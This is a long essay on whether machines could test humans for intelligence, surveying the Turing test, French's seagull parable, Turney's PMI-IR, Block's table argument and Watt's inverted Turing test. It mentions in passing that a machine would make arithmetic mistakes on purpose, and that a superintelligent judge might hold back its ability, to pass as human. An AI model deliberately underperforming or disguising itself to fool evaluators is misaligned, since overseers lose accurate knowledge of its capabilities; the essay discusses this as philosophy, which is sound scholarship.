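# Can Machines Test Humans for Intelligence? Turing-Style Tests and Their Assumptions

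## Turing's imitation game and what it assumes about people

The Turing test is a proposed way to decide whether a machine can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden parties, one human and one machine, and tries to work out which is which. The machine passes if judges mistake it for the human often enough. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), calling it the "imitation game". Since then, people have argued mostly about whether any machine passes and what a pass would prove, while taking the intelligence of the humans in the game for granted.

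The reverse question is whether humans would pass a test set by a far more capable machine. That machine is usually imagined as a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. The question is hard to state clearly, partly because "intelligent" has two ordinary senses. Shieber (2004), a computer scientist introducing a collection of papers on the test, points out that Turing used the word to mean capable of thought, whereas a parent who calls a child intelligent usually means something more. A superintelligent examiner might well rank humans as not very smart, but whether it could find that they don't think at all is a separate question. Turing's game helps show what such a finding would require.

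### How the game works

Turing first described the game without a machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from a judge (C), whom Turing called the interrogator and who knows them only as X and Y. The judge asks them questions to find out which is the man. The man tries to make the judge choose wrongly, so if asked about his hair, he may claim a shingled cut with strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help the judge, probably best by telling the truth, but insisting that she is the woman doesn't help because the man can type the same thing. Ideally, the players answer by teleprinter so that the judge can't hear their voices.

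Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the judge will go wrong as often as before. This question replaces "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. Later in the paper, a man takes the part of B. In the version most people know today, a judge has to tell one human from one machine. Turing called the hidden parties "witnesses", a convenient word because it covers both humans and machines.

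The judge may ask about almost anything. In Turing's samples, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge ("I never could write poetry"), solves a small chess problem after fifteen seconds, and takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764, answering 105621 instead of 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he says later that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise expose it.

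Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. He did not set this as a pass mark, though people who stage the test often treat the figures as its rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes the prediction from the test, in which the percentage, the time and the number of exchanges can all be adjusted. In Shieber's version, the judge plays many rounds, and the machine passes if the judge does no better than guessing.

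Those repeated rounds matter for the human witness too. The judge has to call one witness the human and the other the machine, so whenever the machine wins, the judge has called a person a machine. As Shieber notes, even if both witnesses were people, one would be labelled the machine, which is why a single failure indicates nothing. Suppose a program reached the 30 per cent error rate in Turing's prediction. Judges would then be mislabelling the human in nearly a third of the rounds. Those errors would count as evidence about the machine, but nobody would conclude from them that the person thinks less than other people.

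Two years later, Turing replaced the lone judge with a jury. He described the new format in Turing and Braithwaite's *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion that also included the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. The jury has to decide "quite a number of times" whether it is questioning a man or a machine, and sometimes it is questioning a real man. The machine passes if it deceives a "considerable proportion" of the jurors. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, notes that the script also lets jurors ask "anything" and lets the machine use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more like a man. Turing thought it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred.

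Each juror in this version questions one witness, who may be human or machine, so a human can fail without being compared with a machine. Humans therefore have their own pass rate, the share of verdicts in which jurors correctly call them human. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing worried that jurors would be so afraid of the embarrassment of mistaking a machine for a human that they would answer "machine" every time "without proper consideration". The human pass rate would then fall to zero for a reason unrelated to the witnesses' minds.

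### Two remarks about the game in reverse

Turing spent only a few sentences on the reverse game, in which a man tries to pass for a machine. He wrote that the odds in the original game might seem unfair to the machine, because a man would do very badly in the reverse one. His "slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic" would give him away at once.

The paper's closest example of a human taking a machine's test is a man who pretends to be a machine and is given away by his slow, inaccurate arithmetic. Turing doesn't suggest that this failure shows the man can't think, and that would be an odd reading of the result. A little earlier, he says he doesn't wish to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Communicating by text removes both of those disadvantages. But arithmetic can still be tested by teleprinter, so a machine judge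 could use it to identify the humans without changing the rules.

Turing also considered the objection that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He called this objection a very strong one, but answered that it need not trouble us if a machine does learn to play the game well. That answer seems right for machines that pass, but if a machine fails, the game doesn't show whether it thinks in a way unlike ours.

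In his introduction to Turing's paper in *The Essential Turing*, the philosopher Jack Copeland (2004) writes that success in the game is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary, just as breathing spontaneously is sufficient for being alive although some living people don't do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a machine whose morals forbid it to lie. However intelligent it was, it would fail the game if asked "Are you a machine?"

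The same reasoning applies to people. If a superintelligence held an imitation game in which humans had to pass for superintelligences, the humans would presumably fail, but their failure would not settle whether they think.

Two remarks Turing made outside the paper also suggest that he didn't regard humans as the only possible judges, or as the only kind of thinker. In 1949 he told *The Times* that a sonnet by a machine "will be better appreciated by another machine", and around 1951 he wrote to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley that a thinking machine would be "another species of the thinking genus". The first remark is at least half a joke. The historian Bernardo Gonçalves quotes both in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024).

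### What the comparison takes for granted

Shieber compares Turing's game to measuring length. To tell whether something is a metre long, you hold it against an object "postulated to be a meter long" and see whether the two differ in length. To tell whether something is intelligent, you compare it with an entity postulated to be intelligent, which in Turing's game is a human being. In both cases, you assume the standard is right and don't check it while using it. We can use the term "human standard" for the assumption that humans are intelligent and that other things are to be measured against them.

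How firm the human standard is depends on whether humans define thinking or are only one example of it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science raises the possibility that humans are the paradigm case of thinking, in the way that the original metre stick in Paris fixed the meaning of "metre". In that case, the answer to "Are humans intelligent?" is trivial, and an examiner who said no would merely be using the word differently. But thinking may instead be a characteristic that insects and humans share. The postulate that humans are intelligent would then be a factual claim that could turn out false, or true only to a degree. The reverse question is worth asking only on this second view.

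Length is such an uncontroversial property that the metre example hides most of what the comparison needs. In Turing's game it needs at least four assumptions:

1. The human witness is intelligent. Turing defends this only in passing. To the sceptic who says that each person can be sure only of their own thinking, he replies that people usually keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He also mentions that examiners already play the game with B left out, in the oral examination or viva voce, to discover whether somebody understands a thing or has learnt it "parrot fashion". So people do sit something like a Turing test, but what is in doubt there is their grasp of a subject.
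2. The judge is competent, that is, able to notice the differences that matter and willing to look for them. A jury that always answers "machine" is not.
3. Indistinguishability is enough. The computer pioneers Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected in 1956 that a machine could in principle look up every reply in a gigantic table, and so pass without thinking. Copeland replies that no real computer could store such a table and search it in reasonable time, and that Turing only needed his principle to hold in the actual world.
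4. Conversation reveals what matters. Turing liked the text channel because it separates intellectual capacities from physical ones. The philosopher Robert French later objected that conversation also picks up a good deal that is merely human.

Gonçalves shows that chess had been Turing's preferred testing ground since 1946. In 1949 the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess because its rules can be written down, and Jefferson, drawing on Descartes, presented speech as what separates the human mind from the animal one. Turing moved to conversation as a concession to them. If this is right, the test relies on an ability that human sceptics had chosen as their own speciality, and a machine deciding what to test would have no obvious reason to choose the same one.

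In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. A test can give consistent results and still have poor construct validity. The imitation game would be such a test if it detected a humanlike manner rather than thinking, and so would a machine's test of humans that mostly measured how fast they do arithmetic.

Of the test's assumptions, the judge's competence looks shakiest when the judge is a superintelligence. Turing wanted "average" judges who were not experts on machines. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) explains why with a passage from a report Turing wrote in 1948. Turing says that whether we regard something as intelligent is "determined as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing itself. We are less tempted to see intelligence in something when we can explain and predict its behaviour,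 so two people can disagree about the same object because one of them has found out the rules it follows. Experts on machines know such rules, so they are likely to explain the intelligence away.

Turing was writing about machines, but his reasoning doesn't depend on the subject being a machine. A superintelligence that could predict people in detail would be to them roughly what the expert is to the program, and might be just as disinclined to call them intelligent. Its verdict would show how much such judgments depend on the judge, not that people lack intelligence. Turing made this point two years before he published the game, and it is probably the most useful thing he wrote for the reverse question.

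### Definition, criterion or thought experiment

Scholars disagree about whether Turing meant the game to define intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block, Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges and French have all read it that way. If they are right, anything that fails is unintelligent by definition. Copeland finds no textual evidence for this reading. Turing wrote of a "criterion", and on the radio he said "I don't want to give a definition of thinking". His worry about machines that think very differently from a man would also make no sense if thinking just meant doing well in the game. Copeland seems to have the stronger argument.

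Gonçalves reads the game as a thought experiment and thinks that people who treat it as a practical experiment take Turing too literally. He counts four pairings in the paper: a man imitates a woman, a machine imitates a woman, a machine imitates another machine, and a machine imitates a man. Turing never says how many judges a trial would need, which would be careless in a laboratory protocol but fits what the physicist Ernst Mach called the basic method of thought experiments, which is to vary the conditions, continuously if possible. In Mach's example, we imagine a stone raised higher and higher, as far as the Moon. We never reach a height where it seems natural to expect the stone to stop tending to fall, and we come to see the Moon itself as a big stone. Turing's readers already accept that a man can imitate a woman's answers, and his account of universal computers tells them that one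 such machine can imitate another. They should then find it hard to say why a machine could not imitate a person.

Turing also wrote of waiting for the end of the century and "then doing the experiment described", which poses a difficulty for Gonçalves. He takes this as rhetoric, part of a call for research on machines that learn. The two readings may be less opposed than they sound, since a thought experiment can describe a test that somebody later runs. Gonçalves himself says that machines now pass because of large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then hold a conversation. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science maintains that no reported test has met Turing's conditions.

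The four pairings do not include a man who imitates a machine, which Turing mentions only in those few words about arithmetic. By Mach's method, this is one more variation, and an instructive one. Turing explains the digital computer by comparing it to a human clerk who follows a book of rules and has unlimited paper. Given enough time and care, such a clerk could work through a machine's instructions by hand. The man's lower speed and reliability give him away. These are differences of degree, and Turing told Worsley that the difference between machine and brain was "largely a quantitative matter".

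### Three things an examiner can do

A machine can test humans in three roles. It can administer a test that people wrote, as when a computer at a driving-test centre displays multiple-choice questions and marks the answers against a key. It can act as the judge, as when a language model reads a conversation and decides whether the witness is human; the researcher Stuart Watt proposed a test with a machine as judge in 1996. Or it can set the criterion of intelligence. For example, a machine might count only fast, exact arithmetic as thinking, in which case Turing's man would fail.

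In Turing's game, humans administer the test, give the verdict and set the criterion. A machine could administer the test, or even give the verdict, without changing the human standard, and a person who failed would still have fallen short of what other people expect of people. Only a machine that set the criterion could reject the human standard altogether. People could then ask why the property it chose, rather than any other, should be the one that counts, as critics have asked about Turing's choice of conversation.

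## French's seagull test and what a pass in the Turing test measures

A test that compares something unfamiliar with a single familiar example can require many similarities that have nothing to do with the quality being tested. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), Robert French used a parable about seagulls to make this objection to Turing's game. He accepted that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but he thought that only something that had lived a human life could pass, which made the game nearly useless for learning about intelligence in general.

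### The islanders' test for flight

In French's thought experiment, the inhabitants of a large Nordic island know of no flying animals except seagulls. Everyone agrees that seagulls fly, and the island's two philosophers try to define flying. Moving through the air isn't enough, because a pebble tossed into the sea does that. Staying aloft for a long time isn't enough either, because clouds, smoke and children's balloons do that, and neither is having wings and feathers, because penguins have both.

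The philosophers give up on defining flight and devise a test. One radar screen tracks a real seagull and another tracks a machine that supposedly flies. The philosophers may run any experiment they like on the two objects, but may watch them only on the screens. They certify that the machine flies if they can never tell which object is the seagull, and draw no conclusion if they can.

The test correctly excludes bullets, soap bubbles and snowballs, but helicopters, jet aeroplanes, bats, beetles, albatrosses and hummingbirds would fail it too. French suspects that only seagulls would pass, and maybe only seagulls from that island. An inventor might object that dipping in flight, for example, is irrelevant to flying. The philosophers can consistently reply that they only promised a sufficient condition, but their test is for flying the way a Nordic seagull does.

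The seagull is the standard of comparison, like the metre stick in Shieber's analogy, but a metre stick is a standard only for length, while the philosophers compare everything that shows up on radar. French also objects that Turing's test doesn't measure degrees of intelligence. He thinks a spider has a little intelligence, a sparrow more, a dog still more, and so on up to human adults, and that a good test should reflect this at least roughly.

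### Questions that depend on a human life

French argues that Turing's game has any number of equivalents of the dip in flight, even though the witnesses communicate only by typed messages. He calls a question subcognitive if it reveals unconscious mental structure, by which he mainly means the web of associations that a person builds up over a lifetime. His judge first asks people from the same culture as the human witness a list of such questions. She then asks both witnesses the same questions and picks as the human the one whose answers are closer to the group's average.

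Some of the questions test how quickly the witnesses recognise words. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog", and the judge can compare the witnesses' recognition times with those she recorded the day before. Other questions ask the witnesses to rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible an invented word such as "Flugly" is as a child's name for a teddy bear, or as the surname of a glamorous film star. French finds "Flugly" rather cute for the bear, because it calls to mind "snugly", "cuddly" and the Ugly Duckling, but hopeless for the star. A machine can't look the word up, and a judge could invent any number of others.

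Ordinary words work as well. French would rate dry leaves about 4 out of 10 as hiding places. No definition of dry leaves mentions that children hide under piles of them, but few people miss the connection.

French thinks banning such questions wouldn't help, because it would leave the judge with questions like what the capital of France is or how many sides a triangle has. If intelligence involves categorizing things and seeing analogies, the judge needs to ask about those, and people answer such questions from the same web of associations.

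Typed questions can reveal even differences in the body. French imagines someone exactly like us except that their eyes are on their knees. Crawling, cycling and wearing long trousers would all be different for this person, and a judge could find that out by typing. *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) adds an experiment for the witness, who puts their palms together, folds down the two middle fingers so that the knuckles meet, and tries to part each of the other pairs of fingertips in turn. The ring fingers won't separate, a limitation that nobody building a robot hand would have a reason to copy.

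French admits that a judge who asked such questions would also fail many people, including people from other cultures and people with disabilities. He calls them "perfectly intelligent" and says that failing demonstrates nothing. So on his account, some humans already fail the human version of the test for reasons unrelated to how well they think.

### A machine's own associations

French later used the same kind of question against Watt's test, in which the judge is a machine, but his argument can also defend humans who fail such a test. Suppose a community of machines sensed the world by radio, and a machine judge asked the others to rate brick walls as windows. Radio waves go through brick fairly well, so the machines might answer 7, whereas most people would say 0 or 1. After a few hundred such questions the judge could easily pick out the human, but the answers would be as poor a measure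 of the human's intelligence as the knee-eyed person's answers are of theirs. French thinks that any intelligent being needs some underlying web of associations, but not necessarily the human one. The human in this test has such a web, and the judge can identify them only because it differs from the machines' web.

This defence covers only failures that come from being different. A machine might instead ask people to learn a new concept from three examples, and failure there would show more than an unfamiliar upbringing. French says that a theory of intelligence should be about the ability to categorise, generalise, make analogies and learn, so he couldn't dismiss poor human results on those. But he also holds that questions about these abilities always draw on the witness's particular associations. A machine's analogy problems might be easy for other machines partly because machines share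 experiences that people lack. It is hard to see how the examiner could separate that advantage from real skill at analogy if French is right that the two are inseparable.

### Turney's search engine

French thought that living as a human was virtually the only way to acquire human associations. Peter Turney, a computer scientist at the National Research Council of Canada, disagreed. In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (Turney, 2001), he accepted that the Turing test is too strong and that a truly alien intellect would fail it, but he set out to show that a computer with no body could answer French's questions using the web.

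His program, PMI-IR, measures how strongly two words go together. It starts from a quantity called pointwise mutual information. For words *a* and *b* this is

log₂ [ p(*a* and *b*) / ( p(*a*) × p(*b*) ) ]

where p(*a*) is the probability that a page contains *a*, and p(*a* and *b*) the probability that the two occur together. The result is zero if they occur together exactly as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. To rank several candidates against the same word, it is enough to work out what fraction of the pages containing each candidate also have that word, usually within ten words of it. Turney got the page counts from AltaVista, a search engine that then covered about 350 million pages. On 80 synonym questions from an English test for foreign students, the program scored 74 per cent. Applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries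 averaged 64.5 per cent.

For "Flugly", Turney searched for capitalised words beginning with "Flu". French had asked about the name for a film star, a teddy bear and an accountant in a W. C. Fields comedy. Such a word appeared near "actress" on 1 of the 12,216 pages that also contained "glamorous", near "accountant" on 4 of 21,682 pages that mentioned a movie, and near "bear" on 421 of 508,833 pages with "teddy". Turney had decided beforehand to scale the fractions linearly from 1 to 10. The film star got 1, the accountant 2 and the teddy bear 10, the order French had predicted.

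The result is ingenious, but the evidence for it is weak. The film star's rating came from a single page about an advertising campaign by the National Fluid Milk Processors Promotion Board, where the matching word was "Fluid". A wet bath towel and a hospital corridor both scored 5 for smell because the search found neither of them near "nice" or "bad", and Turney had made 5 the default. His evidence that the answers were humanlike was an informal survey. He replied to critics that French had made a claim about what is possible, and that a first attempt was enough to cast doubt on it.

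French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, tested PMI-IR on questions of their own. When 26 undergraduates rated lawyers as various things, they rated slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks highest. PMI-IR rated slimeballs lowest and bastards second lowest, about level with kangaroos. It then rated first names for an Israeli minister and for a Palestinian minister, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. Its ratings of names for fathers and for mothers correlated at 0.99, and it rated "John" highest for both. Texts that mention fathers usually mention mothers nearby, and PMI-IR had no way to register that fathers are men.

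French and Labiouse also used the program to rate the intelligence of various things. Men, women, boys and girls scored higher than flowers and walls, "as one might hope", but cows scored higher than Americans, and dogs and dolphins scored far higher than both. So a machine scored people for intelligence, and French and Labiouse took the scores purely as evidence against the machine. They were surely right to, but they gave no argument for it and relied on the human standard, as nearly anyone would.

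In their last argument, French and Labiouse supposed that Turney had a better program. A well-informed judge would run it before the test, remove every question it answered like a person, and ask the rest. They doubted that any method based on word co-occurrence would ever leave her without questions.

### What language models change

Language models have no human body either, and they also learn from text. But a model learns to predict each word from a long stretch of preceding text, so it can pick up far more than which words are neighbours. Current models have no difficulty with questions about whether mothers are women or which first names suit which minister. They can also explain why a banana split might count as medicine. French and Labiouse, thinking of the ice cream a child gets after having their tonsils out, used this as an example of what co-occurrence could never capture. On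 the kinds of question they tried, their pessimism about text looks mistaken. Turney's suggestion that human writing contains a lot of latent subcognitive knowledge has held up much better than his program.

French's stricter claim, that the machine would invariably fail, is harder to settle. "Flugly" is no longer much use as a test because a model's training data may well include French's papers. Turney could check the handful of pages behind his smallest counts for this problem, but checking all of a language model's training data is much harder. Chatting fluently is also easier than matching a polled average over hundreds of ratings and recognition times. A judge could still remove the questions a model answers well and look for others, but whether she catches the machine would then depend on which questions she finds, which is weaker than French's claim.

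The people who wrote the text had bodies, so the answers may still come from human experience. But it seems possible to give those answers without having had the experience.

People could therefore, in principle, prepare for the reversed test by reading a great deal of machine writing, but they might be bad at learning this way. Glenberg and Mehta (2008) report two experiments in which people struggled to work out even roughly what new symbols meant solely from which symbols occurred together. Glenberg and Mehta were arguing against the theory that meaning consists only of such patterns. A machine examiner might score this as a human weakness, but people seldom need the skill because they can learn a word by having someone point at the thing.

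If a system can learn to resemble us from our records, passing the Turing test no longer guarantees that it has lived anything like a human life, and some philosophers doubt that passing guarantees thought. This doesn't affect the seagull parable, which is about what failing the test means.

### Block's table and McDermott's answer

In 1981 Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* described in detail how a machine could pass with Shannon and McCarthy's table of replies. The number of exchanges that two people could type in an hour is unimaginably large but finite. In Block's design, programmers record all those in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a recorded exchange that begins with it and prints the second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds an exchange that begins with those three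 sentences and prints the fourth.

This machine would have a sensible reply to anything, but Block says it would have "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers did all the thinking. He compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so his brilliant play is no evidence of his own ability.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. If he is right, conversation is only indirect evidence of intelligence, even in people. Somebody with a phenomenal memory could memorise a set of Chinese replies without knowing any Chinese. Block also considers what he would say if all humans worked like his machine, a possibility he thinks is far-fetched given what psychologists have found. He isn't sure, but if "intelligence" refers to whatever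 humans do, he would have to call the machine intelligent too.

Block also discusses an objection closer to the reverse question. Beings with very different minds might have their own word, "shmintelligence", which doesn't apply to us, and it's unclear why intelligence should be any better. Block answers that he faults his machine for lacking a certain richness, not for being different from people. This richness may have to do with using general principles to learn and solve problems, though he admits that he can't say much more about it. A superintelligence could make the same complaint about people, and Block doesn't indicate how much richness is enough. He does remark that a being with a far better memory than ours would find human conversation as repetitious as that of a machine on a thousand-year loop.

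The computer scientist Drew McDermott thinks that philosophers have accepted the table argument far too easily. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, sets three ground rules for it:

1. The table must be complete, with no programming tricks to shrink it. Even if the judge may type only 500 characters at a time, and mostly common words, a single turn allows more than 10³⁶⁷ different messages. McDermott puts the number of branching points in the whole table at about 1 followed by 17,500 zeros, which would not fit in the visible universe. Block had conceded something like this and said that he needed the machine to be only logically possible.
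2. Nobody may have composed the replies by acting out every conversation. Otherwise the judge is really talking to the actors, with a delay.
3. We must leave open that a program could model a human mind, apart perhaps from conscious experience. If no program could, every program that passed would be unintelligent and the table would add nothing to the argument.

McDermott then describes another way to get the table. It starts with a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha. The program runs in a loop: it reads a message, updates its stored information, and replies. Because the test lasts an hour, the loop runs only a limited number of times. Compilers, which translate code into a form a computer can run, often speed up a loop by writing out its repetitions one after another. Doing this for every message the judge could send, and repeatedly simplifying the result, leaves only a vast set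 of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, print that". These instructions amount to Block's table, and no human composed the replies. McDermott asks at which step the program stopped being intelligent, if it was intelligent at the start.

Block could reply that converting the program into a table preserves its output but moves the work of arriving at the replies to before the conversation, and that under psychologism, intelligence depends on that work. Intelligence need not disappear at one sharp step, just as no single lost hair makes a man bald. So the argument probably doesn't refute Block, as McDermott believes it does. McDermott's more modest claim, that nobody can dismiss the table's intelligence out of hand, is more convincing. It is easy to call the machine a toaster when picturing the short search routine, but much harder when considering what the table would have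 to contain.

McDermott has a similar complaint about the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle described in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to one another. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he produces replies that look like a native speaker's. He understands none of it, and Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Block's argument applies only to programs of a certain kind, while Searle's would apply to all of them. According to McDermott, both arguments tempt us to imagine a person doing the job of one part of a computer, then judge the whole machine by what that person doesn't know. The man in the room is intelligent, but the people outside couldn't discover this from his Chinese replies.

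### Whether it matters who the judge is

Block also distrusted the judges. Some might recognize an intelligent machine by its "machinish" style and mark it down out of chauvinism, and others are gullible. Joseph Weizenbaum's early program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and replying with stock questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block thought it silly to make the nature of thought depend on reactions like hers.

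Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, believes that Turing made intelligence depend partly on the judge. She cites his 1948 report, where the remark about "our own state of mind and training" comes just before an early form of the game. In that game, a poor chess player faces either another poor player or a "paper machine", a chess program that someone carries out by hand, and may find it hard to tell which. Turing also calls intelligence an "emotional concept" in the report. Proudfoot takes him to mean that the judge's response helps determine whether a machine thinks, so the test has no observer-independent fact to uncover. She calls this position externalist. One could also call it response-dependent, like the view that being red is a matter of looking red to normal people in ordinary light.

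The 1948 passage may not support that strong a conclusion. Turing wrote about the extent to which we "regard" something as behaving intelligently, and this can depend on our training even if whether it actually behaves intelligently does not. He also gave the object's properties an equal role. The passage still counts against the common reading of Turing as a behaviourist, which Proudfoot also disputes.

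If Proudfoot is right, the choice of judge matters a great deal. For colours, we specify normal observers, and a superintelligence is hardly the average judge Turing had in mind. Perhaps only human responses determine what "intelligent" means, in which case the superintelligence's verdict on us is irrelevant, much as a bee's ultraviolet vision is irrelevant when we call a petal white. Or perhaps each judge's response counts for that judge, so the same woman is intelligent to her neighbours and unintelligent to the superintelligence, with no further question about who is right. Proudfoot discusses only machines and doesn't choose between these views. Block would presumably reject both and say that a judge who finds people easy to predict must still examine how they arrive at what they say.

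## Watt's inverted test and other tests in which machines judge

If a verdict of intelligence depends partly on the judge, it makes sense to test the judge as well as the witness. In *Naive psychology and the inverted Turing test* (1996), Stuart Watt proposed doing this by making a machine the judge. He wanted to know whether the machine would attribute minds to the same things people do, and the humans it questioned were there mainly to test it. Later proposals have humans and machines judge one another, which comes closer to letting a machine examine people, though the scoring still does a lot to protect the humans.

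### What the judge brings to the test

Watt started from naive psychology, the everyday human ability to see others as having minds and to predict their behavior accordingly. In *The Naive Psychology Manifesto* he described it as seeing one another "as minds rather than as bodies". He thought that it evolved because people in complex societies need to predict each other, and that every judge in Turing's game relies on it, usually without noticing.

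Philosophers have long asked whether anyone can know that other people have minds. In his doctoral thesis, *Seeing things as people*, Watt (1998) asked instead how people decide in practice. They do so partly by checking how similar the other party is to themselves. Watt says this is invalid as an argument, but he claims only that people do it.

Watt's evidence includes a 1993 experiment in which Eddy and colleagues asked people about the minds of various animals. People credited some species with more of a mental life than others, roughly in the order of the popular but mistaken "evolutionary ladder". He compares this to a very short Turing test in which the judge sees the witness but can't talk to it.

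Watt doubts that hiding the witness's appearance behind a teleprinter, as Turing proposed, makes the judge neutral. When he was writing, people mostly associated typing at a terminal with dumb machines, so the teleprinter may have led judges to expect a machine. He thought judges might reach different verdicts over a telephone. The example is dated, since people now type to their friends all day, but if typing suggests something different to judges today, that tends to support his general point.

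Watt also wrote a program that imitates the way people attribute minds, and tried it on Searle's Chinese room. The program attributes intelligence to the room until it has information about the man inside, then withdraws the attribution, as Searle did. Watt admits the imitation is very shallow. Still, the program follows one human pattern of attributing minds, though nobody would think it understands the man in the room.

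Watt wonders whether intelligence is a joint property of the system, the observer and their interaction, which is close to Proudfoot's reading of Turing. The inverted test requires only the weaker claim that people's attributions follow regular patterns, because then we can ask whether a machine's attributions follow them too.

Psychologists already have tests for part of this ability. In a typical false belief test, a child watches one puppet put a toy away and leave, and then sees another puppet move the toy. The child is asked where the first puppet will look. A child who understands that the puppet has a false belief will name the old hiding place. Watt thinks this is hard to turn into a typed test, because the puppets become people the witness only reads about and the question becomes hypothetical. But he is confident that enough text can reveal naive psychology. Jane Austen's readers,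 for example, can tell how gifted she was at it from her writing alone.

### The pass condition and its possible outcomes

In the inverted test, the machine judge questions pairs of witnesses. The judge passes if it cannot tell apart two humans, or a human and a machine that passes the normal Turing test, but can tell a human from a machine that human judges would identify as a machine (Watt's 1996 article, quoted in Walsh 2017, *The Meta-Turing Test*).

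The thesis gives a slightly different version, in which the judge must fail to detect a machine "of the same class as itself". This works only if the judge could itself pass for human. If people could easily detect machines of its class, the judge would have to both distinguish them from humans and fail to do so. The 1996 wording avoids that problem. Watt adds that, more generally, the machine's powers of discrimination should be equivalent to a human's.

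Suppose the judge sees many pairs of each kind and always has to say which witness is the machine. A judge who is only guessing will be right about half the time. The main possible outcomes are these:

| Two humans | Human and a machine that passes the normal test | Human and a machine that fails it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consistent choice | Right about half the time | Usually right | Passes |
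| No consistent choice | Right about half the time | Right about half the time | Fails because it misses what people notice |
| No consistent choice | Usually right | Usually right | Fails because it notices more than people do |
| Keeps calling the same person the machine | Any result | Any result | Fails because it sees a difference that should not count |

Tossing a coin would produce the results in the second row. The coin does as well as any human on the first two kinds of pair, so only the third can distinguish it from a human judge. Watt similarly observes that a machine could trivially fake an inability to discriminate, but he thinks that faking a human level of discrimination would take much the same knowledge and skill as passing the normal test.

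The third row is odd because a judge can fail by being better than people at telling machines from humans. A judge that picked up tiny regularities in word choice, for example, could catch machines that fool every human, and it would fail the test. A superintelligence would presumably fail this way too unless it held back, much as Turing expected his machine to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose. Such a failure would not show that the judge was less intelligent than the people it outperformed. French's seagull objection seems to apply here as well, because only judges that judge the way humans do can pass the inverted test. Watt might not have minded, because he wanted to study human naive psychology.

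The last row covers real people who seem like machines. When both witnesses are human, neither is the right answer, so a judge that keeps choosing the same one must be reacting to some other trait, such as stiff prose or foreign syntax. Human judges may react to these traits too. Suppose they mistake a certain stiff writer for the machine in 80 per cent of rounds against other people. Under the literal pass condition, a machine judge must not do this, while Watt's general statement implies that it should. I think the general statement fits his purpose better, but it has the uncomfortable result that a machine could do well on his test by calling a real person a machine, provided that people make the same mistake.

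We learn nothing about the person from the verdict in either version. If the machine calls somebody a machine and human judges disagree, the machine loses marks. The machine gives the verdicts, but people still set the criterion, because its verdicts have to match those of human judges.

### Whether the inverted test adds anything

One could object that the inverted test is redundant. A judge in an ordinary Turing test can ask about anything, so she could paste in two conversations and ask the witness which one involved a machine. The inverted test would be one more question in the normal test. Watt discusses a similar dispute about the "Total Turing test", proposed by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which the machine also needs a robot body that behaves like a human one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the body was unnecessary because typed questions can already reveal whether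 the witness has such abilities.

Watt largely concedes that, with no time limit and a sufficiently critical judge, the normal test should be enough to detect naive psychology. But he doubts that human judges can be that critical, because people attribute mental states to almost anything. In the inverted test, people only compare the machine's verdicts with a set of human verdicts, so they don't have to decide whether the machine seems to have a mind.

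This is a practical advantage, but it doesn't remove human credulity from the test. The machine is scored on how closely its judgments match people's, so if those people mistake a simple chatbot for a human, the machine has to make the same mistake to pass.

Watt takes another reason for inverting the test from the sociologist Harry Collins. When a machine says something slightly off, a human judge tends to repair it without thinking, by supplying a sensible meaning. In the ordinary test, this helps the machine. Collins argued that machines couldn't do the same for us, because people learn this skill by growing up in a society. A machine judge has to do the repairing itself, for instance by recognising that a garbled answer came from a tired person and not from a broken program.

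Another worry is that a machine judging an exact copy of itself may have special knowledge of how the copy works. Watt answers that the ordinary test has the same problem. If the judge and the human witness were identical twins raised apart, the judge could ask what colour the witness's eyes are. In both tests, the remedy is to choose participants who don't have this kind of access to each other.

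### A judge that only marks a quiz

A more damaging objection is that a program could pass the inverted test without recognising minds. Walsh reports that Watt himself and others, including French in 1996, recognised how easy cheating would be. Walsh's example uses the Winograd Schema Challenge, a quiz about ambiguous pronouns. In one question, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the test-taker must say what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. In an online experiment with 160 sample questions, people got 92 per cent right. The best program in the 2016 competition got 58 per cent.

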